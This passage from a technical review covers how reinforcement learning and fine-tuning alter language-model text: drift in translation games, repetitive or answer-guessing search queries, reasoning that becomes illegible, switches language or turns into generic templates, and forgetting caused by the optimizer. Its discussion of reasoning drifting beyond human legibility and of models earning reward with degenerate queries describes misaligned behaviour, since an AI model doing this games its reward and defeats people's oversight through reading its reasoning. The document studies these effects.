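The fluency reward restored grammar better than meaning. On the TED talks, the share of cases in which the model produced "to" where the reference had it rose from 0.22 to 0.55, but the same measure for adjectives fell from 0.32 to 0.21. Adding the image reward raised the adjective figure to 0.33, and the researchers saw no cases like "punk" with both rewards. The image reward alone did little for the English, however, and it needs a picture for every training example. A search agent usually has no pictures, although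 a developer could check in other ways whether a query matches the question.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, found a remedy that needs neither pictures nor a separate fluency model. It repeats these steps:

1. Copy the current model, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the translation game for a limited number of steps.
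3. Have the teacher translate the French training sentences into English.
4. Train the student to imitate those translations for a limited number of steps.
5. Let the German translator adjust to the new student.

The idea is that a short period of imitation passes on regular patterns more easily than odd ones. The researchers' measurements support this. After most rounds of imitation, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

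Ordinary training in their version of the game raised the German score from 15.7 to 27.0 but lowered the English score from 29.4 to 19.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score to 28.3 and kept the English score at about its original level. Mixing the original translation data into the training could protect the English slightly better, but the settings that did so gave German scores 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than seeded iterated learning.

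The protection lasted only while the procedure continued. When Lu and colleagues switched back to ordinary training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English score soon fell sharply. Even with the procedure, the model had trouble with rare words.

A search agent with a fixed engine should be less prone to faults of meaning than these pairs of translators. "Punk" could come to mean "child" only because the second model learned the new meaning. If a search agent used "punk" to mean "child", an ordinary engine would return pages about punks, the agent would tend to answer wrongly, and training would make the query less likely. This protection weakens if a developer trains the engine together with the agent. A fixed engine also does little to prevent faults of form, since it may ignore bad grammar or even, like BiDAF, respond well to repeated words.

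### Queries in recent search agents

Few studies have measured the query text of agents trained like Search-R1. Most of those that have done so count repeated searches, and they define repetition differently. The simplest method counts identical queries. *ModalSearcher* (2026) counts two searches as repeats if the similarity of their queries is above 0.9 and at least three of their five results are the same. *SeekerGym* (2026) gives each query a diversity score:

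diversity(q) = 1 − the highest similarity between q and any earlier query.

Similarity here is the cosine between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A query nearly the same as an earlier one, with a similarity of 0.95, has a diversity of 0.05.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest before-and-after figures in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions using up to three searches of Wikipedia. They compared GRPO with RLOO, a similar algorithm that scores each attempt against the average of the others, and with their own method, ECA. The table shows the 3B model's results across seven test sets.

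| Training | Attempts with a repeated query | Searches per attempt | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.9% | 2.28 | 21.8% |
| RLOO | 54.1% | 3.00 | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 42.4% | 3.00 | 37.2% |
| ECA-Horizon | 24.8% | 3.00 | 38.2% |

Under GRPO and RLOO, the agent repeated search queries more often even as its answers improved. Part of the increase may come from searching more, because three searches form three pairs of queries that might match, while two form only one. But the ECA agent also used all three searches and repeated queries about as rarely as the starting model, so the extra searches did not have to be repeats.

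The outcome reward helps explain the repetition, because GRPO makes a useless second search more likely whenever the final answer is right. ECA adds a smaller reward for each search, based on whether the documents found from that point on make the correct answer more probable. A search that returns no new documents can't earn this added reward.

The 7B agents repeated a query in fewer than 8.5% of attempts under every method, so repetition may mainly affect small models. In the 3B model, RL also almost eliminated actions that the software could not read, which had appeared in 10.6% of attempts before training.

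*Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives further evidence of narrowing. Two existing RL search agents, AutoRefine and ReSeek, made fewer unique queries as training went on, but the paper's own agent did not. Such a decline can mean that an agent repeats itself more or searches less, and in the extreme case it stops searching altogether.

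The case most like ActiveQA is a model that writes queries for PubMed, a database of medical research. *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for the share of relevant papers that appeared in the first 3,000 results. One version reasoned before writing each query, while another wrote the query directly. By step 400, the version without reasoning was earning rewards for wordy queries. By step 600, it was repeating terms such as "ovarian atrophy" many times in a single query.

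This repetition was probably not the best way to search PubMed. The version without reasoning found 51.9% of the relevant papers, up from 9.5% before training, while the version with reasoning found 65.1% with well-structured queries. Jiang and colleagues think that early rewards for long queries led the version without reasoning to get stuck in a poor strategy. So a model's score can rise while its queries have a real fault, even when the new wording looks like an adaptation to the search engine.

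Their trained models also put guesses at the answer into the query. For the Opera House question, a model might search for "Sydney Opera House architect Denmark" before finding any evidence. On a set of trivia questions, 41.5% of the queries contained such guesses, according to the paper's main text (its appendix gives a higher figure). Retrieval got much worse when the researchers removed the guessed words. A correct guess helps the search, but a wrong one could bring up the wrong pages.

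RL can also make queries more varied, especially when the model starts out repeating itself. In *LiteResearcher* (2026), an agent trained with SFT often failed because it kept sending the same query or opening the same page. RL reduced these loops. The average number of turns fell from about 30 to 24, and the share of attempts that ran out of room fell from about 28% to 2%. *KARL* (2026) reports that RL increased the number of different documents an agent found over a series of searches, although variety was not part of the reward. In *Think Before You Retrieve* (2025), small models trained with GRPO got stuck on unchanged search results less often than versions trained only with SFT.

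These studies used different tasks, search limits and measures, so they can't show when RL reduces or increases repetition. Developers can still target repetition directly, as *SE-Search* (2026) does with a training reward that limits query length and encourages variety.

Even less evidence exists about query length. *Think Before You Retrieve* found that its small trained models wrote much shorter queries than large general models such as Llama 3.1 405B, but that comparison mixes the effects of training and model size. In the PubMed experiments, trained versions of Qwen and Llama found similar shares of the relevant papers even though Qwen's queries were much longer, so length alone is a poor guide to query quality.

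Repetition may be more informative when a developer compares it between familiar and unfamiliar questions. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that agents repeated earlier queries less often on questions like those in their training than on others. The paper suggests that agents fall back on old queries when the search strategies they have learned don't work. It also notes that no public data allows a comparison with how people revise their searches within a session, so researchers cannot yet say how much of this repetition is unusual.

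## How the agent's reasoning text changes

An outcome reward doesn't score the agent's reasoning text, and only the model itself, which keeps changing during training, has to be able to use it. Search queries are more constrained because they have to work on an external search engine. Reasoning should therefore drift more easily than queries, although this is an inference from how the training works, not a measured result.

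This resembles the translation game in which "punk" came to mean "child", except that here the same model writes and reads the text. The reward still affects the reasoning indirectly, since reasoning that leads to good searches becomes more likely. But GRPO also reinforces any odd phrase that happens to appear in a successful attempt.

An outcome reward may not even keep the reasoning useful. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with RL on 40 reasoning tasks. To test its reasoning, they cut it short at each token, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. They also gave the reasoning, with the answer deleted, to a second model and checked whether that model's answer changed when it could also see the question.

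The reasoning came to have less effect on the model's own answer on 19 of the 40 tasks, and became less sufficient for the second model to work out the answer on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well, so preserving the reasoning would have earned little extra reward. A small amount of SFT on good reasoning before RL raised both measures. A search agent may depend more on its reasoning, because it has to turn each set of results into the next query.

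### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller give the most formal account of how reasoning can drift. Written out for reasoning and answers together, their measure of drift is:

drift(π) = E[KL(P(z,y|x) ‖ π(z,y|x))],

where x is the prompt, z the reasoning, y the answer, P human language and π the model. The average runs over prompts. They prove three results:

- RL with an outcome reward permits unlimited drift, even if expected reward never falls.
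- SFT has a finite limit on drift, which depends on the training data and the starting model.
- Whatever cap a developer puts on drift, some looser cap would allow a higher maximum reward.

The proof for RL uses a mixture of two models. With probability 1/(n+1), the mixture behaves like the starting model. Otherwise it writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Suppose the starting model is right 40% of the time. With n = 9, the mixture is right 94% of the time, and its drift has grown by about ln 10, or 2.3 nats. With n = 99, it is right 99.4% of the time, and the increase is 4.6 nats. Drift can keep growing this way without limit and without lowering the reward.

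But a training algorithm does not have to follow that path. Sullivan and Koller say that RL allows drift but does not necessarily cause it, and they cite the finding that models trained with RL tend to stay close to the starting model. The theorem also covers only training on reward alone, so it does not apply to runs with a KL penalty, such as those in *Search-R1*.

An agent's text can be readable even when this measure is large. The distribution of human language is the first argument of the divergence, so the measure rises whenever a model stops using phrasings that people use. An agent that always explained a given answer in the same clear words would have very large drift by this definition, but its explanations would be easy to follow.

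The limit for SFT exists because training never moves the model further from its training data, as measured by the loss, than it was at the start, and the data stays a fixed distance from human language. But the limit can be very high. One factor is the largest ratio, over all possible outputs, between an output's probability in human language and its probability in the training data. If that ratio is 1,000 and the starting model is 5 nats from the data, the formula in the proof gives a limit of at least about 6,000 nats. The ratio could be far larger for long texts.

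Fixed training data may also contain strange reasoning text. If a developer runs SFT on trajectories from an agent whose reasoning has already drifted, the new model will learn to write the same way. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular SFT run may drift more than a particular RL run on the same task.

The result about caps is the most worrying, because people may want to check what an agent is doing by reading its reasoning. In the proof, the highest-scoring model puts all its probability on one answer. People sometimes give other answers, so this model's drift is infinite. Any model with finite drift therefore scores a little lower, and could raise its score by moving towards the highest-scoring model.

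That movement can happen entirely in the answers. Suppose people asked about the architect of the Opera House would say "Denmark" 90% of the time and "Australia" 10% of the time. An agent that cuts "Australia" to 0.1% has drifted by 0.37 nats, even if its reasoning is in perfect English. Cutting it to one in a million raises the drift to 1.06 nats but adds less than 0.1 percentage points to accuracy. The theorem does not determine how much reward a developer must give up for a given cap on drift, and in this example a reasonable cap would reduce reward very little.

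Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that answers alone can satisfy the theorem, but they argue that this is still drift when a task is too hard for people. If the model writes the mistaken reasoning a person would write and then gives the right answer, its words no longer mean what they used to. They don't consider that a few experts may reason correctly about the problem in plain language, and that a model could learn to write like them. Its writing would then drift from the average person's but remain readable.

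The theorem also doesn't imply that protecting language must lower the score of an actual training run, since training rarely reaches the maximum. In the translation game, adding a fluency reward improved both the English and the German.

### The arithmetic experiment

Sullivan and Koller suspected that RL causes drift mainly when a task is new to the model. If the model can already do the task, RL only has to make an existing behavior more frequent, but otherwise it has to find new behavior, and the model may pick up odd language in the process.

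To test this, they trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. These were base models, with no instruction training. They trained each model five times with SFT and five times with a variant of GRPO. For each run, they picked the checkpoint that scored best on 128 held-out problems. Because the two methods reached different scores, they also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy.

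They measured legibility as a stand-in for the reasoning's distance from human language. Reasoning counts as legible if other readers can predict the answer it leads to. They cut each piece of reasoning at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and showed each fragment, without the question, to three other instruction-tuned models. Those models had to guess the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

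| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, last answer given | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy before training, first or last answer | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy after RL | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy after SFT | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Legibility, RL minus SFT, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility, RL minus SFT, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

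The legibility figures are areas between two curves, not percentages. RL left Llama's and Gemma's reasoning less legible than SFT did, but made almost no difference for Qwen. Before training, Qwen often solved the problem but then went on to invent and answer new questions, so its last answer was wrong. About two thirds of its gain from RL came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could rarely solve the problems, so they had more to learn.

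This fits the hypothesis, but Qwen differs from the other two models in ways besides how new the task was to it. With only one model that didn't drift and two that did, we can't tell whether novelty or another difference between the model families explains the result.

A gap in legibility between the RL and SFT models could come from an improvement under SFT as well as from a decline under RL. The SFT models had learned to imitate written solutions, which may have made their reasoning more legible than the starting models'. Legibility scores for the starting models would help to separate the two effects.

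The example outputs suggest mild drift. For a problem about buying shoes, the Llama model trained with SFT wrote that John bought 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The RL version began, "The shoes for John's 3 children are 2 pairs of shoes", and took much longer to reach the same answer. In another problem, the RL version had to subtract 2 from 25 and wrote "2 - 25 = 23". One Gemma model trained with SFT made a similar mistake, writing "10 - 15 = 5".

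Wordiness might explain part of the difference in scores. An agent that restates the facts before calculating reaches its answer later, so a reader who sees half of the text sees less of the calculation. That would lower the legibility score even if every sentence were clear.

Sullivan and Koller also tested whether a model's five RL runs had drifted in the same direction. They asked each trained model to guess answers from the reasoning of the others trained by the same method. The RL runs did this less well than the SFT runs for Llama (−0.17) and Gemma (−0.09), but better for Qwen (+0.56). The Llama and Gemma RL runs had apparently developed different habits despite sharing a starting model and data. If larger agents behave this way, a second agent trained the same way may be poorly suited to checking the first one's reasoning.

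Sullivan and Koller list several limits. Their models were small, they used one dataset, and the drift was much milder than in some leading models. They also did not test whether capping drift lowers reward.

### Illegible reasoning in larger models

Stronger examples come from models trained on much more than school arithmetic. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, found during an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models. The fragment includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." before the model turns to its final code.

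*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) used an AI judge to find apparently meaningless passages in otherwise sound reasoning from leading models. Removing these passages made the models perform considerably worse, which suggests that the models were using them. The passages may contain a private vocabulary, or the extra tokens may have given the models more computation before they answered, whatever the words were. Deleting part of a text can also disrupt a model because it has not seen reasoning with gaps.

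Sullivan and Koller tested the extra-computation explanation in their own small models by replacing the reasoning with reasoning of similar length from a different problem. The probability of the original answer fell in every run, so the content of the reasoning mattered in those models.

More capable models may write reasoning that is harder to follow, but the two are only weakly related. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They gave increasingly long portions of each piece to much weaker models and measured legibility by how often those models reached the right answer. Across the 12 models, accuracy and legibility had a rank correlation of −0.39.

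The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th for legibility, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, came first. Short reasoning tended to leave out steps that a weak reader needed, although the correlation was still −0.37 after Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. They compared finished models from different developers, so their results can't show that RL made any of them less legible.

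### Switching languages

A change of language is easier to spot and count than a change of meaning. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward for correct answers and for separating the reasoning from the answer, whatever language the reasoning was in. The model's accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

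DeepSeek's remedy for the later R1 model included a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In the company's separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency declined steadily during RL without this reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower.

Sullivan and Koller see this small drawback as consistent with their theorem about caps. They doubt that mixing languages is always drift, since bilingual people do it too. Whether or not it is drift, mixing is a problem for an agent whose users read only one of the languages.

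*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) measured the change more closely. The researchers translated GSM8K into five languages and trained small models on each with GRPO. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B on test problems in the same language:

| Language | Share of words in that language, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 95.5% → 94.1% | 62.0% → 69.4% |
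| Japanese | 97.0% → 96.4% | 56.0% → 62.6% |
| Korean | 90.5% → 82.4% | 46.8% → 61.3% |
| Thai | 94.2% → 84.1% | 58.3% → 74.6% |
| Ukrainian | 82.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 70.9% |

In Ukrainian, the model's reasoning switched almost completely to English, and its accuracy jumped during the same part of training. Some sampled attempts were in English, and these more often reached the right answer, so each success made the model more likely to use English again. But a large gain did not always require a switch, since accuracy rose nearly as much in Thai while most of the reasoning stayed in Thai.

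Training on harder problems made models more likely to switch languages. A small Qwen model trained on the Korean problems still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps. When more difficult problems were added, that share fell to 14.5%, while accuracy was 47.5% instead of 43.1% on GSM8K and 46.7% instead of 27.1% on a harder test set. In the Ukrainian run, a reward for staying in the right language almost entirely prevented the switch but reduced the gain in accuracy.

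A search agent could also start switching to English in its reasoning if English pages answer its questions more often than pages in other languages. Someone who asks about the Opera House in Ukrainian might then get a correct answer with reasoning they can't read. Counting the words in each language would be an easy way to detect this, but it would miss words whose meaning has changed within one language.

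### Fluent templates that ignore the question

Reasoning can also stay in ordinary language but lose its connection to the task. A search agent might write, "I need more information, so I will search for the key terms," before every query. This sentence would pass a fluency check, but it would fit almost any question.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. Unlike training collapse, it can begin while the agent is still succeeding. In their main experiments, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with several RL algorithms on tasks such as navigation puzzles and arithmetic. The model's reasoning became less specific to the input well before task success declined, so a steady reward did not rule out template collapse.

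Developers often monitor entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is. Wang and colleagues explain why this can miss templates with a standard identity:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X).

H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, and H(Z|X) is its variety across repeated attempts at the same input. The mutual information I(X;Z) is how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it.

Suppose an agent receives two questions equally often. If it picks at random from four stock phrases whatever the question, the entropy of its text given the question, H(Z|X), is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and the mutual information between text and question is zero. If it instead uses two of the phrases for one question and the other two for the second, H(Z|X) and the mutual information are each 0.69 nats. The total entropy is the same in both cases, but H(Z|X) is higher when the agent ignores the question.

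Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues use a matching test. They take a piece of reasoning, compute its probability after every prompt in the batch, and check whether the prompt that produced it gives the highest value. With 64 prompts, reasoning that doesn't depend on its prompt would match 1.6% of the time. The test needs no second model, and it can detect a template that looks varied. An agent could still pass by copying the question into its reasoning without using it.

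Across training runs with different settings, one measure of mutual information correlated moderately with final task success, with a rank correlation of +0.39. The entropy measures correlated more weakly, between −0.11 and −0.14.

Wang and colleagues attribute templates to prompts on which all attempts earn similar rewards. On these prompts, the reward has little influence on the update, but other terms, such as a KL penalty, still apply regardless of the prompt's content. To test this idea, they trained separate models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using only a quarter of the prompts at each step. The model trained on the prompts with the most varied rewards succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the one trained on the least varied. The first model also scored higher on their measure of input dependence, at 0.95 against 0.73.

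Their remedy is to skip the prompts whose rewards vary least. The usual version ranks prompts by the variance of their rewards and keeps the top ones until they account for 90% of the total. With PPO, this raised average success over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%, but with GRPO it lowered success on FrozenLake, a navigation task, by 3 points.

A comparison of filters on Sokoban shows how loosely success and input dependence can be related:

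| Prompts kept for training | Best success rate | Reasoning matched to its prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% |
| Top prompts, up to 90% of total reward variance | 38% | 84% |
| Prompts with at least 20% of the highest variance | 45% | 36% |
| Prompts chosen by response length | 16% | 91% |

Of these four agents, the most successful had the least specific reasoning, and the least successful had the most specific. A Sokoban agent can make good moves without describing the board, but a search agent has to put at least some details of the question into its queries. If a search agent's reasoning becomes generic while its queries still name the Opera House and its architect, the model may be working out what to search for in its internal computation or in the queries themselves, rather than in the reasoning text.

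## Why narrow training changes text it never touched

A search agent's training data may contain no Python code or thank-you notes, yet training on it can make the agent worse at writing both. Shared weights make this possible but don't explain why a word that never appears in the data becomes less likely. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trace a large part of the damage to the output layer, the last layer of the model, where each token has its own weights.

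### How absent words lose probability

At each position, the earlier layers turn the preceding text into a list of numbers, h. The output layer holds another list, w_t, for every token t in the vocabulary. The product of the two lists (h·w_t) is the token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_t = exp(h·w_t) / Σ_j exp(h·w_j)

If the correct next token is y, the loss is −ln p_y. Its gradient, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, is

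∂L/∂w_t = (p_t − 1[t = y]) h,

where 1[t = y] equals 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. Training moves the weights against the gradient. The correct token's weights move towards h, which raises its score in similar contexts. The weights of every other token move away from h, in proportion to that token's probability. A token that is sometimes correct moves both ways, but a token that never appears in the training data only moves away.

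With plain gradient descent this would do little harm, because the step is tiny when the token's probability is tiny. But most developers train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Leaving out weight decay, a separate term that shrinks the weights, Adam's step is

Δθ = −η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

Here η is the learning rate, m̂ is a running average of the gradient, v̂ is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If the gradient has nearly the same value g at every step, m̂ is about g and √v̂ is about |g|. The fraction is then close to 1 or −1, so the weight moves by almost the full learning rate even when g is small.

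Suppose two absent words have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 at every position, and one entry of h always equals 1. The gradients of the matching weights are then 0.001 and 0.000001. The table gives the size of each step as a percentage of the learning rate.

| Optimizer | Word with probability 0.001 | Word with probability 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
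| Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 99.999% | 99.0% |
| Adam, ε = 10⁻⁴ | 90.9% | 1.0% |

Plain gradient descent moves the rarer word's weight a thousand times less than the more common word's. Adam with the usual ε moves both weights by almost the same amount. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ makes Adam's step for the rarer word about a hundred times smaller and hardly changes its step for the more common one.

Lowering every word's score by the same amount would have no effect, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, distinguishes this harmless shift from a harmful one that affects rare words individually. When a rare word appears, its gradient is suddenly large. This inflates √v̂, so Adam divides the upward step by a large number. In the long gap before the word appears again, √v̂ shrinks, so Adam divides the downward steps by smaller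 and smaller numbers.

Kar worked out where this process settles for a word that appears once every N steps, using a version of Adam without momentum. When N is large, the model's probability for the word, divided by the word's true frequency, approaches

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), with κ = N(1 − β₂).

β₂ controls how long the running average of squared gradients lasts. For a word that appears every 100 steps, β₂ = 0.95 gives κ = 5, and the model's predicted probability for the word settles at about 22% of its true frequency. With β₂ = 0.999, κ is 0.1 and the probability settles at 97.5% of the true frequency. Changing the learning rate changes neither result.

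In a small language model trained on artificial data, the effect was stronger than the formula predicts. When trained using Adam with β₂ = 0.95, the model gave rare words a geometric average of about 7% of their true frequency, compared with about 94% at β₂ = 0.999. Kar leaves open whether the effect is large enough to change how often big models write rare words.

### Tests of the output layer

Han and colleagues trained open models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of new text, usually Korean. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss per token, in nats, on other kinds of text, such as English and code. To find which weights caused the forgetting, they repeated the training with one group of weights fixed at its starting values.

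Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients (√v̂ below 10⁻⁶) reduced forgetting by 31 to 51% in five settings, and the models learned Korean at least as well as they did without freezing. Freezing input weights with equally small gradients barely reduced forgetting. Freezing the same number of weights in the middle layers reduced it by only 0.4 to 12%, so the number of frozen weights alone does not explain the result.

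The output layer accounts for only part of the forgetting. In the same five settings, freezing the middle-layer weights with larger gradients (√v̂ between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴) removed 26 to 57% of the forgetting, but also 1 to 41% of the new learning. Freezing the output weights instead lets a developer reduce forgetting without losing what the training was meant to teach.

A simpler way to slow these weights is to raise ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer alone. A typical output weight in these runs had a √v̂ between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, so it kept less than a thousandth of its step. In code, the change means giving the output layer its own group of optimizer settings. These are the results for Korean, mostly averaged over three runs:

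| Model | Forgetting, usual ε (nats) | Forgetting, raised ε (nats) | Reduction | Change in new learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% | +10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% | +5.4% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% | +1.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% | +0.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% | +2.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% | +0.8% |
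| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% | +1.1% |

The Pythia-410M result is less reliable than it looks. Over six runs, the average reduction was 33% and the model learned 7% less Korean, because two of the runs gained little protection and also learned poorly.

A lower loss may not mean better answers, so Han and colleagues also ran five standard benchmarks on Pythia-6.9B after training it on mathematics. The average score fell by 3.2 points with the usual ε and by 0.5 points with ε increased to 10⁻⁵, a smaller increase than before. The experiment also mixed in 1% of general text.

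The output layer also matters for LoRA, which usually leaves it frozen. When a LoRA run on Qwen2.5-0.5B also trained the output layer, forgetting rose from 0.12 to 2.82 nats. Raising ε for that layer removed 91% of the forgetting. A developer who unfreezes the output layer, perhaps to teach a model new tool-call tokens, therefore risks much more forgetting.

The remedy has clear limits:

- **High learning rates.** Pythia-160M collapsed at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and raising ε made its forgetting worse, at 3.8 nats instead of 3.1.
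- **Familiar vocabulary.** On Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, raising ε removed only 6 to 15% of the forgetting. On KoAlpaca, its Korean counterpart, it removed 30 to 43%.
- **Damage already done.** Editing the output weights after training recovered less than 5% of the loss.
- **Other optimizers.** The explanation depends on Adam's way of scaling each weight separately, so it may not apply to optimizers such as Muon.

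Han and colleagues did not train on agent trajectories. A search agent that reasons in English may be closer to the Alpaca case than to the Korean one, though its sentences are probably less varied than Alpaca's.

They did not test RL either, and the formulas suggest a weaker effect there. Under SFT, every example moves absent words down, but under GRPO, a wrong attempt has a negative advantage, so it moves them up. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the attempts' effects on an absent word nearly cancel if their lengths and contexts are similar.

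### Counting rare words before training

Han and colleagues define vocabulary deficiency as the share of token positions in the old text whose token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. A developer can compute it before training, using only the starting model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), but can measure KL divergence only after training has changed the model.

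In all three models that they compared, forgetting rose with deficiency:

| Model | New data | Vocabulary deficiency | Forgetting (nats) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia-410M | Code | 55.9% | 0.080 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia-410M | Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia-1.4B | Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.056 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia-1.4B | Code | 55.9% | 0.083 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
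| Pythia-1.4B | Korean | 63.2% | 0.512 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Mathematics | 50.6% | 0.026 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Code | 52.5% | 0.181 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Korean | 61.3% | 0.626 | 10⁻⁴ |

For Qwen, the learning rate rises along with deficiency, so either could explain the order. The Pythia comparisons between mathematics and code are fairer because the learning rates match. In a separate run, training Pythia-410M on code at the higher rate used for Korean caused 0.325 nats of forgetting. At that rate, Korean caused about twice as much forgetting as code, compared with eight times as much when code was trained at its lower rate.

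The measure also works only for ranking within one model. Across ten combinations of models and data, its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.60, below the 0.7 threshold for success that Han and colleagues had set in advance.

To apply the count to a search agent, a developer needs samples of the writing worth protecting, such as code and everyday correspondence, and then counts how often each token appears in the parts of the trajectories that the loss covers. The count excludes masked search results, even if they contain "invitation" many times, because a masked token is never a correct answer and so doesn't raise the word's score.

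Suppose the dataset has 5,000 trajectories with 200 trained tokens each, or a million in total. A thousand occurrences in 40 million tokens is the same frequency as 25 in a million, so 25 is a reasonable threshold here. This adjustment is untested, although in Kar's theory, too, the bias depends on how often a word appears per training step. With invented counts, and treating each word or symbol as one token, the calculation looks like this:

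| Text to protect | Occurrences in the agent data | Tokens under 25 | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| return items[::-1] | return 40, items 11, [ 15,000, :: 0, - 700, 1 2,300, ] 15,000 | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| Thank you so much for the invitation | Thank 0, you 6, so 900, much 140, for 7,500, the 41,000, invitation 2 | 3 of 7 | 43% |

In this example, the thank-you note is more exposed to change than the code. A real count would use thousands of passages and be most useful for comparing two candidate datasets for the same starting model.

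Some more elaborate forecasts have also failed. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, made small changes to a model's weights and measured the effect on individual facts. Their measurements predicted the effects of other small changes, with correlations of at least 0.97, but five forecasts of forgetting over a whole training run failed. In one model, forgetting a single fact took a change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the method.

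### Fast suppression and slow loss

A model can also stop writing in a certain way even when its training data is missing no words. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with an artificial grammar in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. Each symbol could expand into several pairs of lower-level symbols, much as one idea can be worded in several ways. They trained a small model on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used all of the symbols but only half of the expansions.

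The deleted expansions quickly fell from half of the model's output to almost none. But when one appeared in a prompt, the model still treated it as equivalent to the remaining expansions and used it to predict what came next. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training steps. A search agent at the same stage might never write a polite request but still understand one.

The two changes depend differently on the learning rate. An Adam step has a size of about η. If all the steps point the same way, a weight travels a distance of ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, the steps partly cancel and the typical distance is only η√t. Reaching a distance d therefore takes

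- d/η steps when the gradient is consistent,
- (d/η)² steps when the movement is random.

With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a distance of 0.01, these are 100 and 10,000 steps. Halving the learning rate raises them to 200 and 40,000.

Luo and colleagues found both patterns when they varied the learning rate η over a tenfold range. The model stopped using the deleted expansions after a time proportional to 1/η and lost the internal representations after a time proportional to 1/η². Consistent gradients therefore seem to drive the first change, and accumulated noise the second. A lower learning rate delays both changes, but it delays the loss of the internal representations more.

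They tested the noise explanation by changing the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The rate of deleted expansions then leveled off, but the representations faded on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the fading. A penalty that pulled the weights towards their starting values delayed or prevented the fading. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, could speed it up.

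Rules that governed more of the sequence also took longer to suppress, so rules for neighboring tokens disappeared first and rules for the whole sequence last. With three expansions kept per symbol, each level of rules took about √3, or 1.7, times as long to suppress as the level below it. The researchers explain this pattern mathematically from the size of the first update, but their explanation holds well only for the lowest level.

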